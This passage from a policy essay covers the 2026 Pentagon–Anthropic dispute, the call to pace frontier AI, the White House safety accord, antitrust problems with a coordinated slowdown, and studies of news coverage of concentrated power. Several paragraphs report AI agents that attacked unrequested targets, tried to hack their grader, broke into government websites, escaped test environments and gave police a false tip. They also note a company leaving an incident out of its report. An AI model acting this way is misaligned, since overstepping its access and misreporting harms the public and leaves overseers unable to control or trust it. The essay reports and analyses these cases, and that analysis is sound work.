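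On 24 February 2026, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second that the military could not do without it.

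Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March.

The boycott threatened Anthropic much more than the loss of the contract did. A contract worth $100 million a year would have been about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at the autumn 2026 rate, but the company feared that the full sanctions would cost it several billion dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. A judge suspended the boycott on 26 March, before most of that damage could happen, but the government had shown how much harm it could threaten by pressuring a company's customers.

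### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws with different review procedures, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, two to one, on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Judge Lin, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
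|---|---|---|
| Law | Defence procurement law from 2010 | Supply-chain security law from 2018 |
| Whose sabotage counts | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Did Claude pose such a risk? | No. The government conceded that it was no riskier than similar models | Yes. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped some government tasks |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
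| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No. It should have had one before the sanctions | Yes. It had a fair chance to respond afterwards |
| Result | Designation struck down, and the wider ban and boycott blocked | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain upheld |

Part of the conflict comes from the wording of the laws. The term "an adversary" hardly fits a company that has offered to help its customer move to another supplier, but "any person" can cover any company. Even so, law professor Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the appeals court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

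The rulings are harder to reconcile on the government's motive. Lin relied on what officials wrote at the time. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the official who had written the case for it emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". He is unlikely to have written that if he believed Anthropic might sabotage military systems.

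The appeals court thought the Pentagon had good reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed. Its opinion raises the possibility of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Lin found that Anthropic could not shut down or change a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem.

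Lin's account of the motive is more convincing, but the Pentagon also had a real need. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. A commander cannot easily rely on software if its maker may object to how it is used. The usual solution is to buy from another supplier, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do. The Pentagon instead invoked a rarely used security law, as the Yale law blog Notice & Comment observes.

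The September ruling could affect other developers, since they also train their models to refuse some requests. The technology trade association CCIA says in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Anthropic told the court that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

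If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Contractors can still use Claude for their other business, and other federal agencies can use it too. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

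### The rivals who said yes

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Canadian Lawyer reports that both OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's demands.

OpenAI may still have kept some limits. It had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his company's place. A contract can allow every lawful use and still include technical controls, so OpenAI's agreement to the Pentagon's main demand does not establish exactly what its models would do. Some OpenAI employees disagreed with the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. They and some Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic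 in their personal capacities.

Anthropic kept its two limits despite strong competitors and severe punishment, which counts against the decision version of crowding out. But the limits applied only to Claude. If another company's model can do the same work without them, Anthropic's refusal protects its own conscience more than the people under surveillance. Fried and Reiter's warning about guardians at one or two companies also applies when the customer that takes its business elsewhere is a government.

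The outcome depends on how easily the customer can replace the supplier. In April, while the Pentagon still called Anthropic a security risk, news reports cited in Lin's order said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos Preview. White House officials also met Amodei to discuss collaborating on the model. Hegseth could point to other vendors for ordinary military uses of Claude, but he probably had no equal substitute for Mythos Preview, and the government went back to Anthropic while trying to exclude it.

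Competition stopped one company from dictating terms to an elected government, as defenders of competition say it should. It also removed a check on that government. People who mainly fear the companies can be pleased, but those who fear an alliance between a president and a compliant AI company have reason to be alarmed.

The dispute also counts against the framing version of crowding out. Trump, Hegseth and Amodei argued openly about who should decide how the military uses AI, and said little about who would win a race. But they mostly treated it as a choice between the president and a company. Congress could also limit surveillance and autonomous weapons by law, and the Pentagon could not escape those limits by changing suppliers.

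## The September 2026 call for a slowdown and the White House accord

In February 2026, OpenAI took Anthropic's place at the Pentagon within hours. In September, the two companies' chief executives publicly agreed that AI was advancing too fast. Seventeen days later, six companies signed a safety accord with President Trump that does not limit the pace of AI development.

### From a resignation to a plan

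Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He worked first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. On 8 September, after deciding to leave the industry, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Evan Hubinger, who leads stress tests of model alignment at Anthropic, stayed at the company but put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Say No?*.

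Anthropic had already called in early June for developers to slow or suspend their work, and Altman had said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. Amodei had also signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay giving two reasons for acting now. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He also thought the industry was taking the Hugging Face break-in too lightly. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

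He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By "pacing" he means that companies continue training but take enough time to make each model safe, and that outsiders confirm they have done so.

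### What Amodei proposed

Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

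Amodei proposed such evaluators mainly to make safety promises verifiable, but they could also help limit concentrated power. With access to the training process, they might notice that a company is making a model secretly loyal to its chief executive, or using a far better model than the one it sells.

Amodei also wants developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He hopes for agreements with authoritarian governments too, above all China. He thinks the most feasible of these would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A promise to test models before release would be harder to get, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still.

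He argues that a country would give up little strategic advantage by slowing down from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares the idea to the treaties that capped missiles during the Cold War. Suppose AI is improving at ten times the normal pace in two countries, and they agree to hold it to three times. If one country is ahead by six months of ordinary progress, it keeps that lead, and its evaluators get more than three times as long to study each generation of models. But if the other country secretly continues at the old pace, it gains seven months of ordinary progress every month and takes the lead in less than four weeks. The agreement therefore needs inspectors who can catch cheating within days or weeks, and checking what runs inside a data centre is much harder than counting missiles in silos.

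### Three endorsements and a president

Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let in evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis, by then Google DeepMind's chair, said the direction was right but the details needed work. Only Amodei and Altman had committed their companies to anything specific, although headlines presented this as a consensus.

Reporters asked Trump the next day whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation. He blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears of things that "won't happen", and added that "whoever wins AI wins". His answer is a clear example of the framing version of crowding out.

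Amodei partly accepts that framing. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Price-fixing is the familiar example, but competitors can hurt customers just as much by agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Suppose Claude and ChatGPT would each become 20% more useful in a year at the same monthly price, but their makers agree to stop at 10%. Subscribers would then pay the same price for a worse product than they would have had without the agreement.

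Four subscribers made roughly this argument in a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they want to represent paying users across the country. They allege that the companies coordinated mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and his rivals endorsed its plan, and that the July letter was an early step. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself. They also do not object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

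A court would first have to find that the companies had made an agreement. Saying that a competitor is right is different from promising to do what he proposes, and companies may lawfully reach the same decision independently. But the plaintiffs can cite more than a few social media posts. Görgen reports that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been meeting since July to plan their own standards body, and a judge might let the plaintiffs ask what else the companies discussed.

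Safety is a weaker antitrust defence than it may seem. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges, but the Court held that companies cannot defend an agreement on the ground that competition itself is harmful. An agreement among AI companies to slow down because racing is dangerous looks similar. Shared technical standards are easier to defend, because courts usually weigh their benefits against any harm to competition.

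Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times what they lost, which would make any company lawyer cautious. In a hypothetical case where 50 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year, the companies would owe $1.8 billion.

Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. The Justice Department can tell companies by letter that it does not intend to sue over a planned agreement, but the letter does not stop subscribers from suing. Congress could exempt the companies from antitrust law. It could also order every developer to slow down, so that they would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement with each other.

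AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion is reasonable for a broad exemption, which could cover deals on prices, hiring or release dates that have little to do with safety. An exemption that covered only the speed of AI-run research, expired after two years and required officials to attend every meeting would be much harder to abuse.

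Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it worked on safety. He was right about the steps he had promised, since no antitrust law stops a company from giving METR a badge, pausing its own training or testing a model for another three months. Antitrust law becomes an obstacle when a company wants to promise its competitors that it will slow down if they do, which is the promise Amodei thinks the industry needs.

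The slowdown can be compared to OPEC, the group of oil exporters that limits production to support prices. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that the AI companies could form a similar group, because Zuckerberg does not want to join and technology executives are too competitive. If Hoffman is right, subscribers have little to fear from a cartel, but the slowdown would fail for the same reason, since one large developer that kept going would put pressure on the others to follow.

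### What six companies signed

On 29 September, Trump hosted a lunch at the White House for some 20 executives and investors. Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. Microsoft's chief executive attended the lunch, but Microsoft was not among the six companies that signed. The accord fits on one page, with the signatures on a second, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

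The signers declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). They agreed on four layers of controls and audits:

| Layer | What each company should do | What the layer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them out of systems they should not enter | How much risk is too much |
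| Internal checks | Give a team the job of confirming that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team can stop a release |
| Outside audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | What the auditor may see and publish |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems | What happens if the directors do nothing |

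The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that laws might follow, but the accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

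The outside audit is a weaker version of what Amodei had proposed. An auditor who visits once a year to check whether the controls work would satisfy the accord, but might never see how the company trains a model. The board committee offers the least protection at a company where one person controls the votes. Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta, so he can choose the directors who would oversee its AI.

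The four layers do not restrict how fast a company may develop AI, whom its models obey, or whether it may keep its best model to itself. Zuckerberg did not want to slow down, but he gave up little by signing.

### Who could say no

In *Who Can Say No?*, published in October, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a way to judge arrangements like this one. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it while stopping still helps, with consequences for those who fail to act. They would ask every AI company who inside it can say no, who is accountable for saying yes, what an outside checker can do when it disagrees, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. They accept an answer only if it includes a named person, a date, a number, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested.

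The accord fails this test. It mentions a team and a committee but no one with authority to stop a model, and it sets no dates or measurements.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would nevertheless start small, with each company recording its important decisions, publishing the names of those responsible, and reporting how long it takes to build a model and how long it takes to check one. If building takes six months and checking takes three, the checkers can keep up. If AI cuts the building time to one month, three more models will be waiting by the time the checkers finish the first. A company could publish these figures on its own, without slowing down or needing an antitrust exemption. Contracts that let an outsider stop a model would come later, followed by laws.

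The paper reviews fifty older mechanisms, including referees in sport and automatic trading halts when share prices move too fast. Almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Banking supervision started as an agreement among the banks and later became law. This history is probably the best argument for Amodei's view of the accord as a start. But referees and trading halts are famous because they lasted, and a list of successes does not show how many voluntary schemes stayed small or disappeared.

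### Incident reports and the Paris Call

The government asked for more within weeks. Anthropic disclosed that its AI had given the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and had used government websites in ways it should not have. The White House then told AI developers to report any security incident and put right the harm it caused. Its Super Intelligence Force warned that the process was "not optional", according to VandeHei and Allen.

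Voluntary reporting had worked badly. By Görgen's account, OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It told the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox, and days later omitted the case from a list of incidents published with its own reporting rules. OpenAI's agents had also accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI had not noticed these intrusions until researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found them. Even a strict duty to report would not have covered these cases until somebody detected them.

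AI companies are likely to take a White House warning seriously after what the Pentagon did to Anthropic. But a duty that depends on the president's displeasure also lets the president decide which companies to punish. New York's law is safer in that respect because it sets a fixed 72-hour deadline.

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Prompt alerts could be useful because a developer that learns how a rival's agents escaped can check its own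 systems the same day.

### What the companies did next

By early December the companies had carried out some of what they promised:

| Promise or proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | At work, according to Amodei |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | Announced in November, with METR and three other organisations |
| Common safety standards | Three developers planned a private standards body for early 2027 |
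| Speed limit on self-improving AI | No agreement and no law, but Anthropic proposed one for legislation |
| Coordination with China | The White House had taken steps towards an incident hotline |
| OpenAI's delay of its share offering | Still in force |

OpenAI also paused training for a second time in late September, after its agents again escaped from a test environment, according to a Fortune headline. The pause was a real sacrifice, though it followed another accident.

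OpenAI and Anthropic kept announcing new products. On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented tools to make its AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 did 41.3% of a set of paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's September model, was about 21%.

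None of these releases clearly broke a promise. Pacing, as Amodei defines it, allows new models, and the companies may have done much of the training before September. But nobody had said how fast was too fast, so no release could have broken the promise. A published figure of the kind Rosenbacke and colleagues want would have made it possible to tell whether one did.

Google DeepMind's position is awkward for a different reason. Its chair had endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan, which would limit recursive self-improvement, but at the end of November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called that process a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

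Anthropic's share offering went ahead in November. David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, had complained in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Altman put off OpenAI's offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions". According to Basu, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it could still raise money for the race while it delayed. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because analysts had doubted that there was enough demand for two giant AI offerings at once.

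In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law built on five principles. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators a place inside the company. The law would also set speed limits, meant to stop AI from completely taking over its own development, and include measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Anthropic's June proposal had centred on testing and the government's power to block a release. Amodei still thinks a complete stop would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

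### Governance breaking through

These events are hard to reconcile with the view that the race silences worries about safety. The leading company called for a slowdown while it was preparing to go public. Its largest rival adopted the main concrete proposal almost at once and announced outside evaluators within two months. Trump mocked the fears in mid-September but signed a document about them by the end of the month, and in October his administration demanded incident reports.

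Amodei argues that competition might help through what he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Altman's quick promise about evaluators fits the theory, although the Hugging Face break-in had given OpenAI enough reason to want outside checks. Amodei also says that the method works best for the leading company, and admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field. The theory may be true, but it is also convenient for Anthropic because it turns commercial success into a contribution to safety.

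Critics can answer that the leader gains most from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that regulatory capture explains a call for a pause. His doubt is reasonable, because a company that wants protection would normally ask for a rule that holds back its competitors but not itself.

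A slowdown's design determines whether it protects the leader. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of a rival. If a rule halves every company's speed, the rival needs four months to reach Anthropic's present level, and Anthropic gets twice as long to sell the best product. If the rule halves the speed only of companies whose AI does most of their research, and Anthropic is the only one, the rival keeps its normal pace and catches up in four months. A limit on recursive self-improvement is closer to the second design. It could bind Anthropic early, since METR thinks AI has already helped double the pace of progress there. On the evidence so far, Tabarrok's doubt looks justified for the speed limit, but the request for a broad antitrust exemption is easier to explain as self-interest.

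### Self-regulation that leaves power where it was

Even a sincere slowdown could leave a few executives in charge. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that those supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. An evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI can inspect and warn, but the company decides how to respond.

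The same few people were also helping to write the rules. Görgen reports that Amodei dined alone with Trump two days before the accord, and the next day took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader. The planned standards body would decide how companies report incidents. Altman told OpenAI's employees that the laboratories would have to create this body without the government. Customers and small developers had no comparable way to be heard, which may be why some subscribers went to court. Their lead lawyer objected to leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" between the world's most powerful technology companies.

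This reading fits the period after 29 September better, because the companies adopted the measures least likely to set them back in the race. Letting in evaluators need not delay a release, and an annual audit is cheap for a company of this size. The proposal nobody adopted was the speed limit, which would have lost them sales or their place in the race. The decision version of crowding out predicts this pattern. However, competition was not the only obstacle to a limit, because the president was unwilling and the legal risk was serious.

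Anthropic's choices about its own research are more revealing, because neither Trump nor antitrust law prevented it from slowing down alone. Amodei committed to evaluators unilaterally but left limits on speed to coordination and government. He explained that the rest of the industry would carry on if Anthropic slowed down alone, which is consistent with the company's earlier decision to drop its pledge on dangerous models.

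Similar evidence comes from OpenAI. According to a New York Times report that Görgen summarises, employees warned managers months before the Hugging Face break-in that nobody was adequately monitoring the new models during tests, and were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. A release schedule does not prove pressure from a rival, but a company without rivals could have moved the date much more easily.

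The evaluators may still shift some power, depending on their contracts. If METR found that a developer was training a model to put its chief executive above the law, METR would need the right to tell the public, or at least a regulator, without the company's permission. Otherwise its report would go to the directors, and at some of these companies the chief executive chooses them.

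## Whether public debate on concentrated power has shrunk

The calls for a slowdown in September 2026 put the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic in the headlines. Critics who hold the attention version of crowding out could argue that this coverage was about the speed of AI and hardly about who controls it. Researchers have sorted news articles and policy documents by subject since ChatGPT appeared, but their results provide only limited evidence for judging that argument.

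### Why a count and a share can disagree

Public debate on concentrated power can grow by one measure and shrink by another. Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 articles about AI in one year, and 100 of them deal with concentrated power. A few years later they publish 10,000, and 300 deal with concentrated power. The number of articles on the subject has tripled, but their share of AI coverage has fallen from 10% to 3%.

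Whether the share of AI articles on the subject or their total number matters more depends on how a reader finds them. A person who reads ten AI articles a week, chosen at random, used to come across the subject every week and now sees it about once every three weeks. A congressional aide who searches for the subject finds three times as much as before. Critics mostly complain that people come across the subject less often, so the share is the better test of their claim.

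But the share also depends on how many articles cover other topics. If 7,000 of the 10,000 later articles are product reviews and stock tips, and none of the original 1,000 were, concentrated power still makes up 10% of the remaining 3,000. The share would then have fallen to 3% only because newspapers had begun to cover AI as a consumer product.

### What the news covers

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that AI coverage increased massively after ChatGPT's release, including in outlets that had paid little attention to AI before. Among the groups of words the study identified as evoking a particular kind of situation, the share that evoked danger or risk also grew. Attention to risk may have been falling before ChatGPT. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a Swedish study, cites earlier research in which 47% of articles centred on AI explicitly discussed risks,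 but mentions of risk were declining by 2020 and 2021.

The press therefore became more worried about AI just as the race to sell it began, which counts against the broad claim that the race made journalists uncritical. This is weaker evidence about the debate on concentrated power, because the worry may be about other risks, such as students cheating with chatbots.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives more detail on which risks the press reports. The researchers gathered English-language online articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out 12,385 that reported harm from AI. The model then sorted the harms into seven categories, and one article could fall into several. Of these articles in American outlets, 37.3% reported social, economic or environmental harm, 31.1%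 reported malicious use, and 20% reported unsafe or unreliable AI systems.

Corporate power has no category of its own in these results. It falls under social and economic harm, along with lost jobs, pollution and the dangers of the AI race. If every article about corporate power had been replaced by one about the dangers of the AI race, the 37.3% would not have changed.

The study also put some complaints about power in other categories. Right-leaning American outlets reported that chatbots promoted left-wing views and recommended left-wing news sources, and the study counted such reports as misuse or discrimination. But a reader who thinks Google is using Gemini to change people's politics is worried about a company's power over the public. The researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they found, partly because of paywalls, so they may have missed much of the business press,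 which follows corporate control closely.

*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) has a similar problem. It sorted about 25,000 articles on generative AI by theme, and the most common themes were companies' development of the technology (19%), regulation and security (16%), and business (13%). An article about Microsoft's hold over OpenAI could have gone under any of the three.

Companies also supply many of the voices in AI coverage, and they did so before ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) cites a 2018 analysis of six mainstream British outlets in which industry led the debate, ahead of academic studies and political speeches. The race to sell chatbots began later, so it cannot have caused industry's lead in that coverage. According to the 2024 paper, uncritical coverage can leave questions of power underexamined.

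### What policy documents cover

Policy documents provide the most direct figures. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 American federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. It used data from a project in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rated how thoroughly each document covered 24 risks. Only 21 documents (3.1%) mentioned the concentration of power and the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and only one covered the subject in detail. By comparison, 123 mentioned AI with dangerous capabilities, 38 mentioned AI that pursues its own goals against human ones, and 251 mentioned competitive dynamics.

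Federal documents thus mention competition twelve times as often as concentrated power. This supports the framing version less strongly than it seems to, because the competition category covers the danger that companies or countries in a race will release unsafe systems. It should therefore include a bill that warns against racing but not a strategy that only urges America to win.

The model may not have kept to that distinction. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the classification project, found that the model tended to count documents as covering a risk when they contained language about governance. Such errors distort the results most for rare subjects. If the model wrongly flagged 2% of the documents for concentrated power, about 14 of the 21 mentions it found would be false, and the true figure could be even lower than 3.1%.

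*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) sorted 883 documents by their main policy goal, both by comparing the meaning of each text with descriptions of five goals and by asking two commercial AI models to classify the documents. Antitrust came out as the main goal of at most nine documents, about 1%, with either method.

However, their method is somewhat unreliable at identifying antitrust. On a scale up to 100, it scored the EU's Digital Markets Act, a law written to restrain the largest platforms, at 50 for antitrust, and the AI section of an American defence bill at 49. DeepSeek's model, given the same descriptions, scored the defence bill at zero. Antitrust is probably as rare in these documents as the results suggest, but the difference between nine documents and four means little.

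| Study | Sample and method | Corporate power | Safety | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues | 12,385 news articles on AI harms, sorted by GPT-4o | No separate category | 20% in the United States | No separate category |
| *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* | About 25,000 news articles, sorted by theme | No separate category | 16%, together with regulation | No separate category |
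| Hung and colleagues | 684 federal documents, rated by Claude | 3.1% | 18% on dangerous capabilities, 5.6% on conflicting goals | 36.7% |
| Carvão and colleagues | 883 policy documents, sorted by main goal with three models | At most 1%, as antitrust | Varies with the model | No separate category |

Both studies of policy documents draw on the same archive, so they are not fully independent. The archive covers documents written specifically about AI and usually leaves out general laws such as the Sherman Act, which was the basis for the orders that make Google share search data with AI companies. A low count may therefore partly reflect that governments deal with corporate power through laws that don't mention AI.

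The forum post *Most AI governance doesn't govern* is consistent with the two studies. It scored 21 laws, standards and company policies on how well they dealt with 29 kinds of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for enforceable provisions. The average was 0.64, and economic and societal risks scored close to zero. The scores are one person's judgments, but they suggest that concentrated power is neglected along with other economic subjects, such as inequality, that have no obvious connection to a race between AI companies.

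None of these studies measures whether public attention to concentrated power has shrunk, because none tracks the share of debate about corporate control from before ChatGPT to the present. They show that American AI policy documents rarely discuss concentrated power, but not whether it was ever a common subject. Splitting the 684 federal documents by year would be a simple start.

### Hearings and summits

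Framing is easier to study in hearings, where lawmakers and witnesses have to explain what they think the problem is. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. It grouped the statements by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators adopted: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American AI companies advance American values and interests.

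Industry was well represented. Leach says ten of sixteen participants came from industry, but the paper's own list has 21 witnesses and classes eight as wholly in the technology industry and three as partly in it.

The idea about American interests is most relevant to the framing version. William Dally of Nvidia asked senators to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area". If the goal is to keep that lead, any limit on Nvidia counts as a drawback. But Leach did not count how often anyone raised corporate power, and some of the quotations can be read differently. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, doubted that developers would pause and compared the industry to a gold rush in which "there are no rules". Leach takes this as acceptance that AI is inevitable, but it also sounds like a complaint that the companies do as they please.

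Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) found that lawmakers began 2023 talking about a new federal agency for AI and ended it discussing rules for particular harms in particular sectors. The group, which represents technology companies, used an AI model to analyse testimony from 28 congressional hearings. An agency that licensed developers would have had to decide who may build the most powerful models, a question that a rule about AI in hiring or medicine does not address. IBM's witness at the first of the Senate hearings had asked for this narrower approach, calling it "precision regulation".

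By 2025 the race itself had become the subject of a Senate hearing. Altman and executives from Microsoft, AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave testified about competition with China, and all four urged Congress to streamline policy for AI projects, according to The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*. Two years earlier Altman had told the Senate that he favoured a licensing agency. Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, called the change a "pivot to jingoism".

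That hearing fits the framing version well, but Congress was not united. The law firm Freshfields reports that when a House subcommittee discussed the power needs of data centres, Republicans called for deregulation and faster building, while Democrats raised market concentration. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, reports that lawmakers at a House roundtable in April 2026 worried about chatbots handling government data and about AI-generated pornography. One congressman feared that a model might stop American forces from taking lethal action it considered immoral. His concern was who controls the model, though he was thinking of the military's power rather than the public's.

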